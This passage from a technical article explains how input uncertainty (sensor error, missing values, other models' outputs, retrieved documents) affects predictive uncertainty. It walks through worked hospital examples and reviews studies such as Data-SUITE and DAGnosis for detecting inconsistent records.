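This difference is hard to interpret because the blood value in this group is, by definition, lower than the oximeter reading, so a model that uses it will tend to predict death more often. Such a model finds more of the patients who die but also produces more false alarms, and the version with the blood value was less accurate overall in this group. Across both kinds of patients, the AUC-ROC differed only marginally between the versions. The study therefore shows that the oximeter's error changes which patients a model flags, but gives weaker evidence that the error makes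 the model much worse at ranking them.

The study also found no statistically significant loss for Black patients as a group, although 3.8% of them had hidden hypoxemia, compared with 2.8% of white patients. Martins and colleagues note that race is an imperfect substitute for skin tone, which the records did not contain. Most patients of any race also had fairly accurate readings, so comparing whole groups dilutes the effect on patients whose readings were less accurate.

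Both versions were trained on the same type of measurement they later received, so the oximeter version could adjust for the oximeter's average error. But three quarters of the patients were white, and a single adjustment for everyone will mostly reflect the largest group. To see how this can affect predictive uncertainty, suppose that in the linear example the sensor reads 1 unit too high for a tenth of the cases, and the model was fitted to the other nine tenths. Its forecasts for the smaller group are 1.6 units too high on average, and its 95% interval contains the outcome in only 88% of those cases. Coverage over all cases is still about 94%, so a test of the whole population would hardly reveal the problem.

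Repeating a measurement does not remove systematic error. Averaging four oximeter readings reduces the random part of the error, but if the device reads 3 points too high for a patient every time, the average will also be too high. Finding the error requires a different kind of measurement, in this case a test of arterial blood.

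## Missing values and features supplied by other models

A feature may also have no recorded value. Many models need a number for every feature, so engineers often fill the gap with an estimate, a practice statisticians call imputation. The model then treats the estimate exactly like a measured value.

Suppose some patients reach the hospital without a creatinine test, and that 80% of them have a true value of 1.0 mg/dL and 20% have 6.0. If the hospital enters the average, 2.0, for all of them, the model gives each a 23% risk of death. With the true values, the risk is 11% for those at 1.0 and 92% for those at 6.0, so the average across all these patients is 27%.

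The figure of 23% is too low for the group because the risk curve bends, which puts the risk at the average creatinine below the average risk. More importantly, a doctor who sees 23% can't tell that a blood test would move this patient's risk to either 11% or 92%. A risk of 27% has an entropy of 0.58 nats, which the test would reduce to 0.33 nats on average. This reduction of 0.25 nats is more than ten times what an exact second measurement would give for the patient with the noisy reading of 3.0.

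Better training corrects only the average prediction. If the model also receives a feature that marks the value as missing, it can learn that 27% of such patients die. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) cites proofs that predicting from imputed data is as good as any other method, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. Those proofs concern the single best prediction, which here is 27%, an average over two very different groups.

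### Filling the gap several times

Multiple imputation preserves the uncertainty about a missing value. The hospital draws several plausible creatinine values from their distribution given the patient's other features, and runs the model once for each. If four draws are 1.0 and one is 6.0, the predicted risk is 11% four times and 92% once.

For numerical forecasts, a rule from the statistician Donald Rubin combines the results. Suppose that with a measured creatinine, the hospital's forecasts of length of stay (3 days plus 0.9 days for every mg/dL) have an error variance of 2.25, or a standard deviation of 1.5 days. The five draws give forecasts of 3.9 days four times and 8.4 days once, with a mean of 4.8. For m draws, the rule is:

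total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

W is the variance within each completed record, 2.25, and B is the variance between the forecasts from different draws, 4.05. The total variance is 7.11, which gives a standard deviation of 2.7 days. A single imputation of 2.0 would give the same forecast with a standard deviation of only 1.5 days. The 1/m term accounts for the error of averaging only five draws. With very many draws, B would approach 3.24 and the total 5.49.

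Rubin's rule was meant for estimates such as regression coefficients, but the same sum gives the error variance of a forecast. The variance does not describe the shape of the distribution. Most of these patients stay about 4 days and the rest more than 8, so a doctor learns more from the separate forecasts than from the mean and variance.

The draws also have to come from the right distribution, which depends on why the values are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

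- Values are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with the patient, as when a technician drops a tube.
- They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on recorded features, as when doctors test fewer young patients and the hospital records age.
- They are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, even after accounting for everything recorded.

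The last case arises if doctors skip the creatinine test for patients who look well and don't record that impression. Values from tested patients would then be too high to use for untested ones, and no one could detect the difference from the existing records.

### Intervals that fail for some patterns of missing values

Conformal prediction seems to avoid these problems because the past errors it relies on include errors on imputed records. Zaffran and colleagues prove that its intervals keep their average coverage whatever the reason for the missing values, as long as the imputation treats all records alike. The new patient then remains exchangeable with the past ones.

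But coverage can be much lower for some patients than the average suggests. Suppose one patient in ten has no creatinine value, the hospital imputes 2.0, and the errors of the other forecasts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 days. An interval of ±2.6 days covers 90% of all patients. It covers 92% of those with a measured creatinine, 74% of those without one, and only 25% of those whose missing value is 6.0. Covering 90% of the patients without a value would take an interval of about ±3.9 days.

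For linear models with normally distributed features, Zaffran and colleagues derive the width of the ideal prediction interval for each pattern of missing features. The width depends on the sum of two variances, the ordinary noise and the part of the missing features' contribution that the observed features cannot predict. In the hospital's case the sum is 2.25 + 0.9² × 4, or 5.49, the same total as multiple imputation with many draws. A missing feature therefore widens the interval most when it has a large effect and is hard to predict from the observed features.

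In a test on artificial data with ten features and a fifth of the values missing, the standard conformal intervals hardly widened as more values went missing, even though the model's input indicated which ones were missing, and coverage fell. The remedy is to hide in the past records the features that the new patient lacks, and then measure the model's errors on those records. One version discards past patients who lack any other feature, while another keeps them but produces wider intervals.

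The researchers also predicted the platelet levels of 28,855 trauma patients from seven features. All the conformal methods covered more than 90% of patients overall, and masking brought the coverage for each pattern of missing values closer to 90%. The standard method covered less than 90% of the patients with no missing values.

Masking has a proven guarantee only if values are missing completely at random and the pattern of missing values gives no further information about the outcome. Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, show that without some such assumption, a method that promises 90% coverage for every pattern must usually return an interval containing every possible outcome when the pattern is rare. This is because the hospital has too few records of patients with that pattern to rule out that their outcomes are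 completely different. Rare patterns are common in practice. With ten features there are 1,023 ways for at least one to be missing, and *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) notes that very few records may be available for any particular pattern.

Later methods try to handle missing values when the fact that they are missing carries information. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem on artificial data with ten features. Ordinary imputation followed by conformal prediction covered the true value in 90.6% of cases overall, but in only 61.8% of cases with the worst pattern of missing values. The paper's method fills the gaps in past records with random draws, then hides the values that the new patient lacks. It gives more weight to the altered records that resemble those of real patients with the same pattern.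 The weights come from a classifier trained to tell the altered records from the real ones.

The coverage guarantee holds for every pattern of missing values, whatever the reason for the gaps, if the weights are exact, but it is weaker if they are estimated. In a test with 100 features, one version covered about 88% of cases and the other 91%. The weights may matter less than the masking. Without the weights, coverage for the worst pattern in the artificial data was still about 89%.

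In November 2026, some of the same researchers dropped imputation. *Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees that can sort a record even when values are missing. The method describes each patient by the trees' outputs and the list of missing features, and learns from past errors how wide the interval should be for each description. The researchers prove 90% coverage for patients missing any given feature. A variant has the same guarantee for each complete pattern of missing features that occurs in the calibration data. For unseen patterns, the guarantee is approximate and depends on how well the description captures the pattern.

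Their most realistic test was to forecast the length of intensive-care stays from 300 features, with 2,331 test cases and 50 patterns of missing values. The average shortfall from 90% coverage across the patterns was less than half a percentage point. When they replaced the trees' outputs with imputed values, the average shortfall was 4.9 points, and 27 of the 50 patterns were below 90%. That count is weak evidence on its own, because the patterns averaged fewer than 50 test cases each and chance alone would put many of them below 90%. The difference in average shortfall is more convincing because both versions were tested on the same cases. The new method's remaining failures were mostly on patterns that hardly occurred in the calibration data, as expected from the 2024 impossibility result.

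### Features that another model predicted

A feature can also be the output of another model. Suppose a classifier examines chest X-rays for pneumonia, and a second model uses the finding to predict death, with a risk of 30% for patients with pneumonia and 5% for the rest. If the classifier puts the probability of pneumonia at 60%, the risk should be:

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%

This assumes that the classifier is calibrated and that the X-ray carries no other information about the risk. If the hospital passes on only the top answer, "pneumonia", the second model returns 30%. It also returns 30% when the classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 51%, although the risk should be 18%. At 49% it returns 5%, although the risk should be 17%. As with the missing creatinine, the problem is that the true finding is unknown and the hospital has filled the gap with a single best guess.

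Training the second model on the classifier's answers corrects for the average error, much as training a model on noisy readings corrects for typical sensor noise. But the second model still can't distinguish an answer the classifier gave 51% probability from one it gave 99%, and the correction will be wrong once the hospital replaces the classifier.

The loss is worse when one mistake does far more harm than another. In an automated car, a detector might give a 90% probability that an object on the road is a plastic bag and a 10% probability that it is a child. The planner, which chooses how to drive, should brake for a 10% chance of a child, but it can't account for that risk if it receives only the label "plastic bag".

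Giving each finding its own probability can be insufficient because errors can be correlated. One blurred X-ray can make three findings wrong together, just as one diluted blood sample can distort several laboratory values.

### Telling a language model how certain the evidence is

A language model can receive a finding and its reliability as text, without retraining. In November 2026, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) tested whether stating the reliability helps, in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*. They asked models to classify an image from a list of evidence about it, once with the evidence alone and once with an added statement of how certain each item was, keeping everything else the same.

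The evidence came from three sources. For bird photographs (the CUB dataset), people had listed visible characteristics and marked each as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". For photographs of four kinds of places, such as parks and supermarkets (SUN), a general vision model called BLIP scored how well each of 20 descriptions matched the image. For skin lesions (Derm7pt), seven small classifiers each predicted one dermatological finding with a confidence, and the language model's task was to classify the lesion as malignant or not.

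The table shows the macro-F1 scores of three language models that did not see the images. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages over the classes. A perfect score is 1.

| Evidence | Model | Without certainty | With certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 7 species | Qwen3-32B | 0.468 | 0.542 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.577 | 0.637 |
| | Phi-4-14B | 0.692 | 0.739 |
| Places, 10 descriptions | Qwen3-32B | 0.607 | 0.868 |
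| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.865 | 0.924 |
| | Phi-4-14B | 0.818 | 0.884 |
| Skin lesions, 7 findings | Qwen3-32B | 0.505 | 0.596 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.630 |
| | Phi-4-14B | 0.544 | 0.547 |

Stating the certainty helped in every case, though sometimes only slightly. Two other models that also received the images gained at most about 2 points (0.02) on the birds, and both classified the places perfectly without help.

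The scores helped most when the list contained weak evidence. As the researchers lengthened the list for the places from the three best-matching descriptions to ten, the three language models together changed 18 correct answers to wrong ones without the scores and seven with them.

A control experiment tested whether the models used the scores or merely reacted to a longer prompt. Each prompt listed the ten descriptions of a place in random order, with the right scores, the same scores shuffled among the descriptions, or no scores. Qwen3 reached 0.656 with the right scores, 0.461 with shuffled scores and 0.390 with none. The other two models also did much better with the right scores than with shuffled ones, so the match between score and description clearly matters. However, Qwen3 and Phi-4 did better with shuffled scores than with none, so some of their gain must have another cause.

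The random order itself reduced accuracy. Without scores, Qwen3 reached 0.607 in the main test but 0.390 here, probably because a list sorted by score already shows which descriptions are most reliable. A ranked list therefore conveys some of the uncertainty even without the scores.

Predictive uncertainty did not fall when answers improved. On the skin lesions, when the stated confidence led Llama to correct a wrong answer, its average entropy rose slightly, from 0.674 to 0.686 nats. This is reasonable, since evidence marked as unreliable should make a prediction less certain, but it makes the language model's entropy a poor indicator of whether the extra information helped. For the places, BLIP's scores predicted fairly well which of the language models' answers were right, with an AUC-ROC of about 0.8. For the birds, the annotators' certainty had little or no value in predicting which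 answers were right.

The study supports passing certainty along, but it doesn't establish how large a gain to expect. The largest improvement came from only 80 photographs of four easily distinguished places. On the skin lesions, the task closest to medical practice, all three language models performed poorly with or without the stated confidence. All five models were small by late-2026 standards. Chatterjee and colleagues did not mix different kinds of scores in one prompt, which a hospital would do if it combined a doctor's "probably" with a classifier's 0.8.

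### Models that consume their own output

Autoregressive models use their own predictions as inputs. A model that forecasts tomorrow's creatinine from today's can forecast a whole week by treating each day's forecast as the next day's measurement. The uncertainty of the forecasts grows with every step, but a model that receives only its last forecast treats that number as exact.

Suppose each daily forecast has an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 mg/dL, and the model multiplies the previous day's deviation from normal by a factor a. If the daily errors are independent, the variance follows:

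new variance = a² × old variance + 0.2²

After seven days, the standard deviation is 0.53 mg/dL if a is 1, and 1.04 if a is 1.2. If a is 0.8, earlier errors shrink each day and the standard deviation never exceeds 0.33. A model that does not account for the uncertainty in its own input would report 0.2 on the seventh day in all three cases.

The model uses the same parameters at every step, so the errors they cause are not independent from day to day. If a equals 1, a model that forecasts 0.1 mg/dL too high each day is 0.7 mg/dL too high after a week, whereas independent daily errors of 0.1 mg/dL would typically add up to about 0.26 mg/dL. For this reason, *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* tracks how uncertainty in the current forecast becomes correlated with uncertainty in the parameters.

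The paper also found that summarising the forecast by a single bell curve at every step becomes unstable. Its alternative, which follows many possible states at once and resamples them as it goes, stayed stable over long periods. Likewise, for the patient whose creatinine is either 1.0 or 6.0, carrying both values forward loses less information than carrying forward their average.

A language model's own output also becomes its input, since each word it writes is part of the input for the next, and an agent may return to its earlier conclusions many times. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer appeared as the user's but as high as 60% when it appeared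 as the model's. A model can therefore become more confident in an early mistake merely because the mistake is in its own output.

### Wrong documents

Many systems search for relevant documents and add them to a language model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The documents serve as the recorded features, and the model's confidence is again conditional on them.

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) found that adding a document, even an irrelevant one, lowered a model's average uncertainty. On one set of questions, the predictive entropy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 1.29 without a document to 1.11 with an irrelevant one and 0.34 with the right one. The drop from irrelevant documents must have come from questions where the model changed its answer, because its entropy rose slightly where the answer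 stayed the same. Uncertainty also tended to fall when adding a document changed the model's answer from right to wrong.

*NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested false documents, whereas those above were only unhelpful or misread. Models received one passage with the correct answer and two written to support a wrong answer, and were asked for an answer with a confidence in per cent. Contradictory evidence should make a reader hesitate, but for both models in this test, average confidence was about the same as with the correct passage alone, and it matched their accuracy much less well. Two irrelevant passages raised the average confidence.

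Liu and colleagues then trained four models on about 2,000 examples in which the model judges each passage before it answers. Averaged over the four models, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from about 41 to 30 percentage points, which is still large. One of their rules is that a model should rely on its own knowledge when passages conflict. That is sensible for established facts, but not for a patient's latest test result, which the model could only learn from the passages.

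These studies used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *When Context Misleads* (2026) suggests that size alone does not help models resist false evidence. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models tended to be misled more often, mainly by false worked examples in the prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a far more capable model, scored only 13.56% on the benchmark's measure of keeping to the true answer. The reported results cover the models' answers but not their confidence, so it remains open whether newer models become less sure when they follow a false document.

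## Checking whether an input fits the training data

Before the downstream model uses a patient's record, a hospital can also compare it with the records in the training data. The comparison doesn't require outcomes, so it works for patients whose outcomes aren't known yet. Some methods score the whole record, while others check each feature against the rest of the record.

### Scores for a whole record

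Suppose the hospital records urea as well as creatinine and standardises both by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The two have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, because failing kidneys raise both. A new patient has a standardised creatinine of 1.5 and a standardised urea of −1.5. Each value is ordinary on its own, since about 13% of the values on a bell curve are at least that far from the average. But the combination is very unusual, because the two usually rise and fall together.

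The straight-line distance from the average doesn't show this. It is 2.1 for the new patient and also 2.1 for a patient with 1.5 on both tests, which is a common combination. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. Its square is:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the record, μ is the average record and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the features. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, this becomes:

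D² = (x₁² + x₂² − 2ρx₁x₂) / (1 − ρ²)

The patient with 1.5 on both tests has a D² of 0.45/0.19, or 2.4, while the patient with 1.5 and −1.5 has a D² of 8.55/0.19, or 45. If the features follow a bell curve, 95% of records have a D² below 6.0 and 99.9% have one below 13.8.

The Mahalanobis distance summarises the training data by one average and one set of correlations. This works badly if the records form separate clusters, because a record halfway between two clusters can lie close to the overall average. Nearest-neighbour methods instead measure how far the new record is from the few past records most similar to it. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how densely past records surround the new one with how densely they surround its neighbours, so a patient from a small, varied group doesn't look unusual just because the group is sparse.

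Density models estimate p(x | D) itself. For a bell curve, the log density falls from its peak by half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so density and distance rank records identically. The density at (1.5, −1.5) is about 1.8 billion times lower than at (1.5, 1.5). Other density models can represent more complicated shapes, but they can also be wrong about which inputs are rare.

Reconstruction methods, such as the autoencoder and PCA in the intensive-care experiments, compress a record, rebuild it, and measure how far the result is from the original. With only creatinine and urea as features, PCA would keep one number, the position along the line on which the two rise together. It would reconstruct the patient with 1.5 on both tests exactly, but would reconstruct values of 1.5 and −1.5 as 0 and 0, an error of 1.5 in each feature.

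This error measures how far a record departs from the usual pattern, so it can miss a record that follows the pattern but has extreme values. A patient with 15 on both tests lies exactly on the line, so PCA reconstructs the record perfectly, although both values are 15 standard deviations above average and D² is 237. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that PCA and linear autoencoders can reconstruct some records perfectly at any distance from the training data. In the paper's experiments, nonlinear autoencoders behaved similarly, both far outside the data and in the gaps between clusters. A hospital that relies on reconstruction error should therefore also check the range of each value, which would catch the patient with 15 on both tests.

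The best score also depends on how many anomalies the past records contain. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) compared 18 methods on 47 datasets. In one version of the test, the past records contained no anomalies, and in the other, they contained the same share of anomalies as the new records. The table gives the average AUC-ROC for some of the methods.

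| Method | Clean past records | Past records with anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.851 | 0.739 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.829 | 0.654 |
| Isolation forest | 0.796 | 0.764 |
| Histograms | 0.774 | 0.744 |
| PCA | 0.767 | 0.725 |
| ZEN | 0.852 | 0.797 |
| FOCUS | 0.859 | 0.800 |

An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a record from all the others. The histogram method estimates the density of each feature separately.

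Nearest neighbours and LOF did well with clean records, but their performance dropped the most when the records contained anomalies. If the hospital's past data already include a few creatinine values in the wrong unit, a new value of 88.4 has close neighbours and looks familiar. Isolation forests were less affected.

ZEN and FOCUS are Bershtman and Cohen's own methods. ZEN looks for nearest neighbours in the internal representation that TabPFN computes for each record. It gives each past record a lower weight the farther that record is from its own neighbours, and divides distances to it by that weight, so a new record next to an isolated past one still looks unusual. FOCUS briefly retrains TabPFN to pull the trusted past records closer together.

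With clean records, these additions hardly mattered. Ordinary nearest neighbours scored almost the same as ZEN and had the best average rank of all the methods. A hospital can start with the simple method if it has carefully checked its past records, but otherwise it has good reason to use a more robust one.

### Why check each feature separately

A score for the whole record can hide an error in one feature. Suppose a record has 50 independent features that follow bell curves. The D² of an ordinary record averages 50, and 95% of records stay below 67.5. If an error puts one feature 4 standard deviations from its average, that feature contributes 16, and the record's D² averages about 65. The record will stay below 67.5 and pass more often than not, even though only about one correct value in 16,000 is that extreme.

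The alternative is to predict each feature from the others and check whether the recorded value is plausible. For the patient with a standardised creatinine of 1.5, the expected urea is 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35. The standard deviation around that value is √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44, so 95% of such patients have a urea between 0.50 and 2.20. The recorded urea of −1.5 is far below this interval.

Such a check can also find some swapped blood tubes that other methods miss. If a swap gives a patient with failing kidneys a falsely normal creatinine result, but the laboratory measures urea from a different tube, the urea will still be high and the two values will conflict.

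Statisticians worked on this idea before machine-learning researchers did. They use the term "cellwise outliers" for single wrong entries in an otherwise sound record. *Conformal Prediction with Cellwise Outliers* (Peng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2009 paper and describes a 2018 algorithm that predicts every entry and flags those whose recorded values are far from the predictions.

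A conflict between two features doesn't show which one is wrong. Given a urea of −1.5, the interval for creatinine runs from −2.20 to −0.50, so the creatinine of 1.5 is outside its interval too. If the hospital adds a third kidney marker that has a correlation of 0.9 with both, and its value is 1.5, the urea is 7.6 standard deviations from its prediction and the other two are each 3.9 from theirs. All three are outside their 95% intervals, because the wrong urea value distorts the predictions for the others. The urea's larger deviation suggests that it is the wrong value, but a method that only records whether each value is inside its interval can't detect this difference.

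### How Data-SUITE works

Data-SUITE (Seedat et al., 2022) uses four steps to check every feature this way without assuming a bell curve.

Data-SUITE first generates artificial records with a copula, a statistical model that represents the distribution of each feature separately from the dependence between features. It uses a vine copula, which builds up this dependence from pairs of features. It generates as many artificial records as there are real ones and adds them to the training data.

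In the second step, PCA compresses every record to half as many numbers as it has features. The third step trains a separate model for each feature to predict that feature from the compressed record. Seedat and colleagues tried several kinds of model and chose decision trees.

The last step uses conformal prediction to turn each prediction into an interval. A second model estimates how large the prediction error usually is for a record of this kind. For feature i, the method then computes a score for every record in a calibration set that it did not use to train the feature models:

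score = |xᵢ − predicted xᵢ| / σᵢ(x)

Here xᵢ is the recorded value and σᵢ(x) is the estimated size of the error. For 95% intervals and 99 calibration records, the method takes the 95th smallest score, ε. The interval for a new record is:

predicted xᵢ ± ε × σᵢ(x)

Suppose ε is 2.2 and the predicted creatinine is 1.2 mg/dL for each of two patients. The usual error is 0.1 for the first, whose other results are typical, and 0.4 for the second, whose other results are less informative. Their intervals are 0.98 to 1.42 and 0.32 to 2.08. A recorded creatinine of 1.8 falls outside the first interval but inside the second.

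Data-SUITE derives two scores from the intervals. A record's inconsistency is the share of its features that lie outside their intervals:

inconsistency = (number of features outside their intervals) / (number of features)

The method calls a record inconsistent if this share exceeds 0.5. A record's uncertainty is the average width of its intervals, with each width divided by the range of the feature:

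uncertainty = average over features of (upper limit − lower limit) / (highest value − lowest value)

If creatinine ranges from 0.5 to 4.0 mg/dL, the two patients' intervals contribute 0.13 and 0.50 to this average. A record can therefore be uncertain without being inconsistent if its features are hard to predict but all lie within their wide intervals.

Feature uncertainty, as Seedat and colleagues define it, refers to poor fit with the training data, not to measurement noise. The interval for a creatinine result, for example, doesn't use the analyser's error rate, so an exact measurement and a poor one with the same result get the same interval. A doctor could easily misread a wide interval as a sign that the blood test was imprecise.

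### A test on artificial records

Seedat and colleagues tested whether these scores can identify records that a downstream model will predict well. They drew 1,000 training and 1,000 test records, each containing three correlated quantities, from a bell-shaped distribution, and trained a linear regression to predict the third quantity from the other two. They added random noise to some test records. They then measured the regression's mean squared error on the 100 test records that each method scored as most certain.

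Five standard methods were each used in two ways: to estimate the uncertainty of the features, as Data-SUITE does, and to estimate the predictive uncertainty of the outcome. The table shows the errors when half the test records had noise.

| Method used to select 100 records | Feature uncertainty | Predictive uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Data-SUITE | 0.197 | not applicable |
| Gaussian process | 0.296 | 0.584 |
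| Ensemble | 0.565 | 0.625 |
| Quantile regression | 0.635 | 0.671 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.692 | 0.684 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.704 | 0.692 |

The error was 0.889 on all the test records and 0.068 on records like those in training, so Data-SUITE removed most of the excess error. The records it flagged as inconsistent had an error of 2.322.

It is less clear that checking features is generally better than measuring predictive uncertainty. The researchers reported results for four distinct combinations of how many records had noise and how strong it was, which gives 20 comparisons between each method's two versions. Feature uncertainty did better in 16 of them. Some of the largest differences came from the Gaussian process, while with dropout, feature uncertainty did better in only two of four comparisons.

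The test's design also favours feature checks. A linear regression on normally distributed data has the same error variance for every clean record, so only noise in the features made some test records harder to predict than others. Predictive uncertainty could outperform feature checks in a test where some patients had correct records but unpredictable outcomes.

The added noise was also very large. The paper gives the noise variance as 2, but the published errors fit a standard deviation of 2, with noise in the two features only. The features have standard deviations of 1.8 and 2.3, so the noise was about as large as the natural differences between records. Data-SUITE can detect such noise because it produces combinations of values that rarely occur in clean data. It would be much worse at finding the errors of a typical blood analyser, which seldom make a record look odd.

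### Tests on real records

For the real datasets, Seedat and colleagues sorted the test records by estimated uncertainty and compared a random forest's accuracy on the most certain and most uncertain ones. They did this for the top and bottom 5% of records, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and averaged the differences. A positive result means the random forest was more accurate on the records with lower estimated uncertainty.

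They chose datasets with different kinds of mismatch between training and test data:

- American prostate-cancer patients for training and British ones for testing, with death as the outcome
- census records of American adults (the Adult dataset), with an income above $50,000 as the outcome
- Australian electricity records from an earlier and a later period, with a rise or fall in price as the outcome

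| Method | Prostate cancer | Adult | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-SUITE | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.08 | −0.15 | −0.005 |
| Conformal prediction without PCA | 0.05 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Ensemble | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Gaussian process | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.01 | −0.16 | 0.15 |
| Quantile regression | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Data-SUITE came first on all three, but the paper doesn't specify whether the other methods estimated feature uncertainty or predictive uncertainty here. So although the paper presents its approach as an alternative to predictive uncertainty, the results don't show which kind of uncertainty is more useful.

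The random forest's result of 0.64 on Adult needs an explanation, because a random forest would not produce it on ordinary census data. The highest possible value of this measure is about 0.67, which requires the model to get half of all the records wrong and the score to separate its right answers perfectly from its wrong ones. To produce 0.64, the random forest must have been right about nearly everyone in one half of the test set and wrong about nearly everyone in the other.

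*DAGnosis* (Huynh, Berrevoets and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same research group, suggests how this could happen. It also used the Adult dataset, but put high-income women in the training data and low-income women in the test data. A model trained on those records learns to predict high incomes for women, and is then wrong about most of the women in the test data. Any score that separates women from men will therefore do well. Seedat and colleagues describe their split only as balanced, but they report that the uncertain group was typically female and the certain group male, which would be consistent with a similar split.

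A second concern is that their lists of features for Adult and Electricity include the outcomes, under the names "salary" and "class". They don't state whether Data-SUITE used these columns. If it did, a woman with a low income could have looked inconsistent because of her income, which the model failed to predict and a deployed system would not know. The list for the prostate-cancer data doesn't include the outcome, and the improvement there was the smallest, at 0.11 against 0.08 for the next best method.

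The prostate-cancer data show how the intervals can help people understand a dataset. American and British patients had similar levels of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, overall. But the British patients whom Data-SUITE flagged as uncertain had different PSA levels from the American patients most similar to them. They also received different treatments and had more additional illnesses. A hospital could use such a finding to decide which patients to add to its training data.

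Seedat and colleagues also checked whether conventional detectors find the same records as Data-SUITE. They used Mahalanobis distance, an isolation forest, a copula-based detector and a combination of several detectors. Only 1% to 18% of the records overlapped, so they conclude that Data-SUITE finds unusual records within the training distribution.

The low overlap shows that the methods disagree, but doesn't show which is right. A detector that flags a tenth of all records at random would also flag about a tenth of Data-SUITE's selection, which is within the reported range. The selected records might also be out-of-distribution in a way that the four detectors missed.

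### Weak points in the design

Data-SUITE calibrates on the mixture of real and artificial records, so its 95% coverage guarantee holds for real patients only as far as the copula reproduces the real distribution. Suppose half the calibration records are artificial, and their prediction errors are 20% smaller than those on real records because the copula smooths out some irregularities. If the errors follow bell curves, an interval that covers 95% of the mixture covers only about 93% of real patients. If the artificial records were instead harder to predict, the intervals would be too wide and would miss more errors in the data.

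A hospital with enough data of its own can easily avoid this problem by calibrating on real records held out of training. Seedat and colleagues call the copula step optional in the software's documentation, and recommend it for small datasets or when users are not allowed to access the original records.

In tests on artificial data, the intervals' coverage was 95% to 97% even when half of the records contained noise. However, high coverage of corrupted records is not necessarily good for a detector, because it will not flag a wrong recorded value that falls inside the interval.

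The PCA step causes a different problem. Data-SUITE predicts each feature from a compressed record that includes that feature, so a wrong value pulls its own prediction towards itself. This matters most when the features are nearly independent. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of only 0.1 and a record has the value 3 for both. Fewer than one record in 3,000 has a Mahalanobis distance that high. If the hospital predicted each feature from the other, the 95% interval would be −1.65 to 2.25, and both values would fall outside it. But PCA keeps only the record's position along the line on which both features rise together, and a linear model reconstructs the record from that position as exactly 3 and 3, so neither value looks wrong.

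Decision trees limit this effect because they cannot predict a value outside the range of the training data. They should therefore catch the creatinine entry of 88.4, unless the model for the usual error predicts a huge error for such a strange record. A moderately wrong value can still shift its own prediction.

The threshold of 0.5 makes Data-SUITE a poor detector of isolated mistakes. In a record with 20 features, at least 11 have to lie outside their intervals for the record to be flagged. One wrong laboratory value gives an inconsistency of only 0.05 if the other features are unaffected. That is no more than expected in a correct record, because 95% intervals exclude one correct value in 20 on average.

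Seedat and colleagues chose the threshold by varying it and observing the downstream model's accuracy, which stayed steady at low thresholds and dropped at around 0.5 on all three datasets. This procedure is suited to finding groups of patients for whom the model does badly. A hospital would have to look at the individual intervals to find a mistyped creatinine value.

### Choosing which features to compare

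DAGnosis, the successor to Data-SUITE, makes each of these choices differently. It learns a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a diagram in which arrows connect features that depend directly on one another and never form a loop. For each feature, it uses the graph to find the smallest set of other features that contains all the available information about that feature. In hospital data, the set for creatinine might include urea and age but leave out body temperature. DAGnosis predicts the feature from this set alone, so the feature's recorded value cannot influence the prediction.

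The method calibrates an interval for each feature on held-out real records, and flags a record if any feature is outside its interval. Huynh and colleagues made the intervals wider to limit false alarms. With 20 features, each interval covers 99.5% of correct values, so at most about a tenth of ordinary records should be flagged.

The comparison of DAGnosis and Data-SUITE used artificial records with 20 features and measured how well each method detected records in which two features depended on the others in a changed way. When neural networks generated the data from a graph with 10 arrows, DAGnosis had an F1 score of 0.93 and Data-SUITE 0.75. With 40 arrows, the scores were 0.84 and 0.76. The differences were smaller for linear relationships, with scores of 0.85 and 0.81 for 10 arrows.

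A third version predicted each feature directly from all the others, without PCA or a graph. It scored 0.78 in the first test, little better than Data-SUITE. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving out irrelevant features, which left the models less noise to fit in their 1,000 training records.

DAGnosis is also much better at identifying which features are inconsistent. When researchers altered only the last of four features in a test, Data-SUITE flagged an average of 3.48 features in each inconsistent record, while DAGnosis flagged 1.05.

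These tests favour DAGnosis because the researchers generated the data from the kind of graph it uses. However, with 100 features, DAGnosis outscored Data-SUITE even when its graph contained mistakes. It scored 0.79 with a graph learned from the data and 0.63 with one that differed from the true graph in 40 places, while Data-SUITE scored 0.49. On the Adult dataset, withholding predictions for the records that DAGnosis flagged made the remaining predictions more accurate than withholding them for the records that Data-SUITE flagged.

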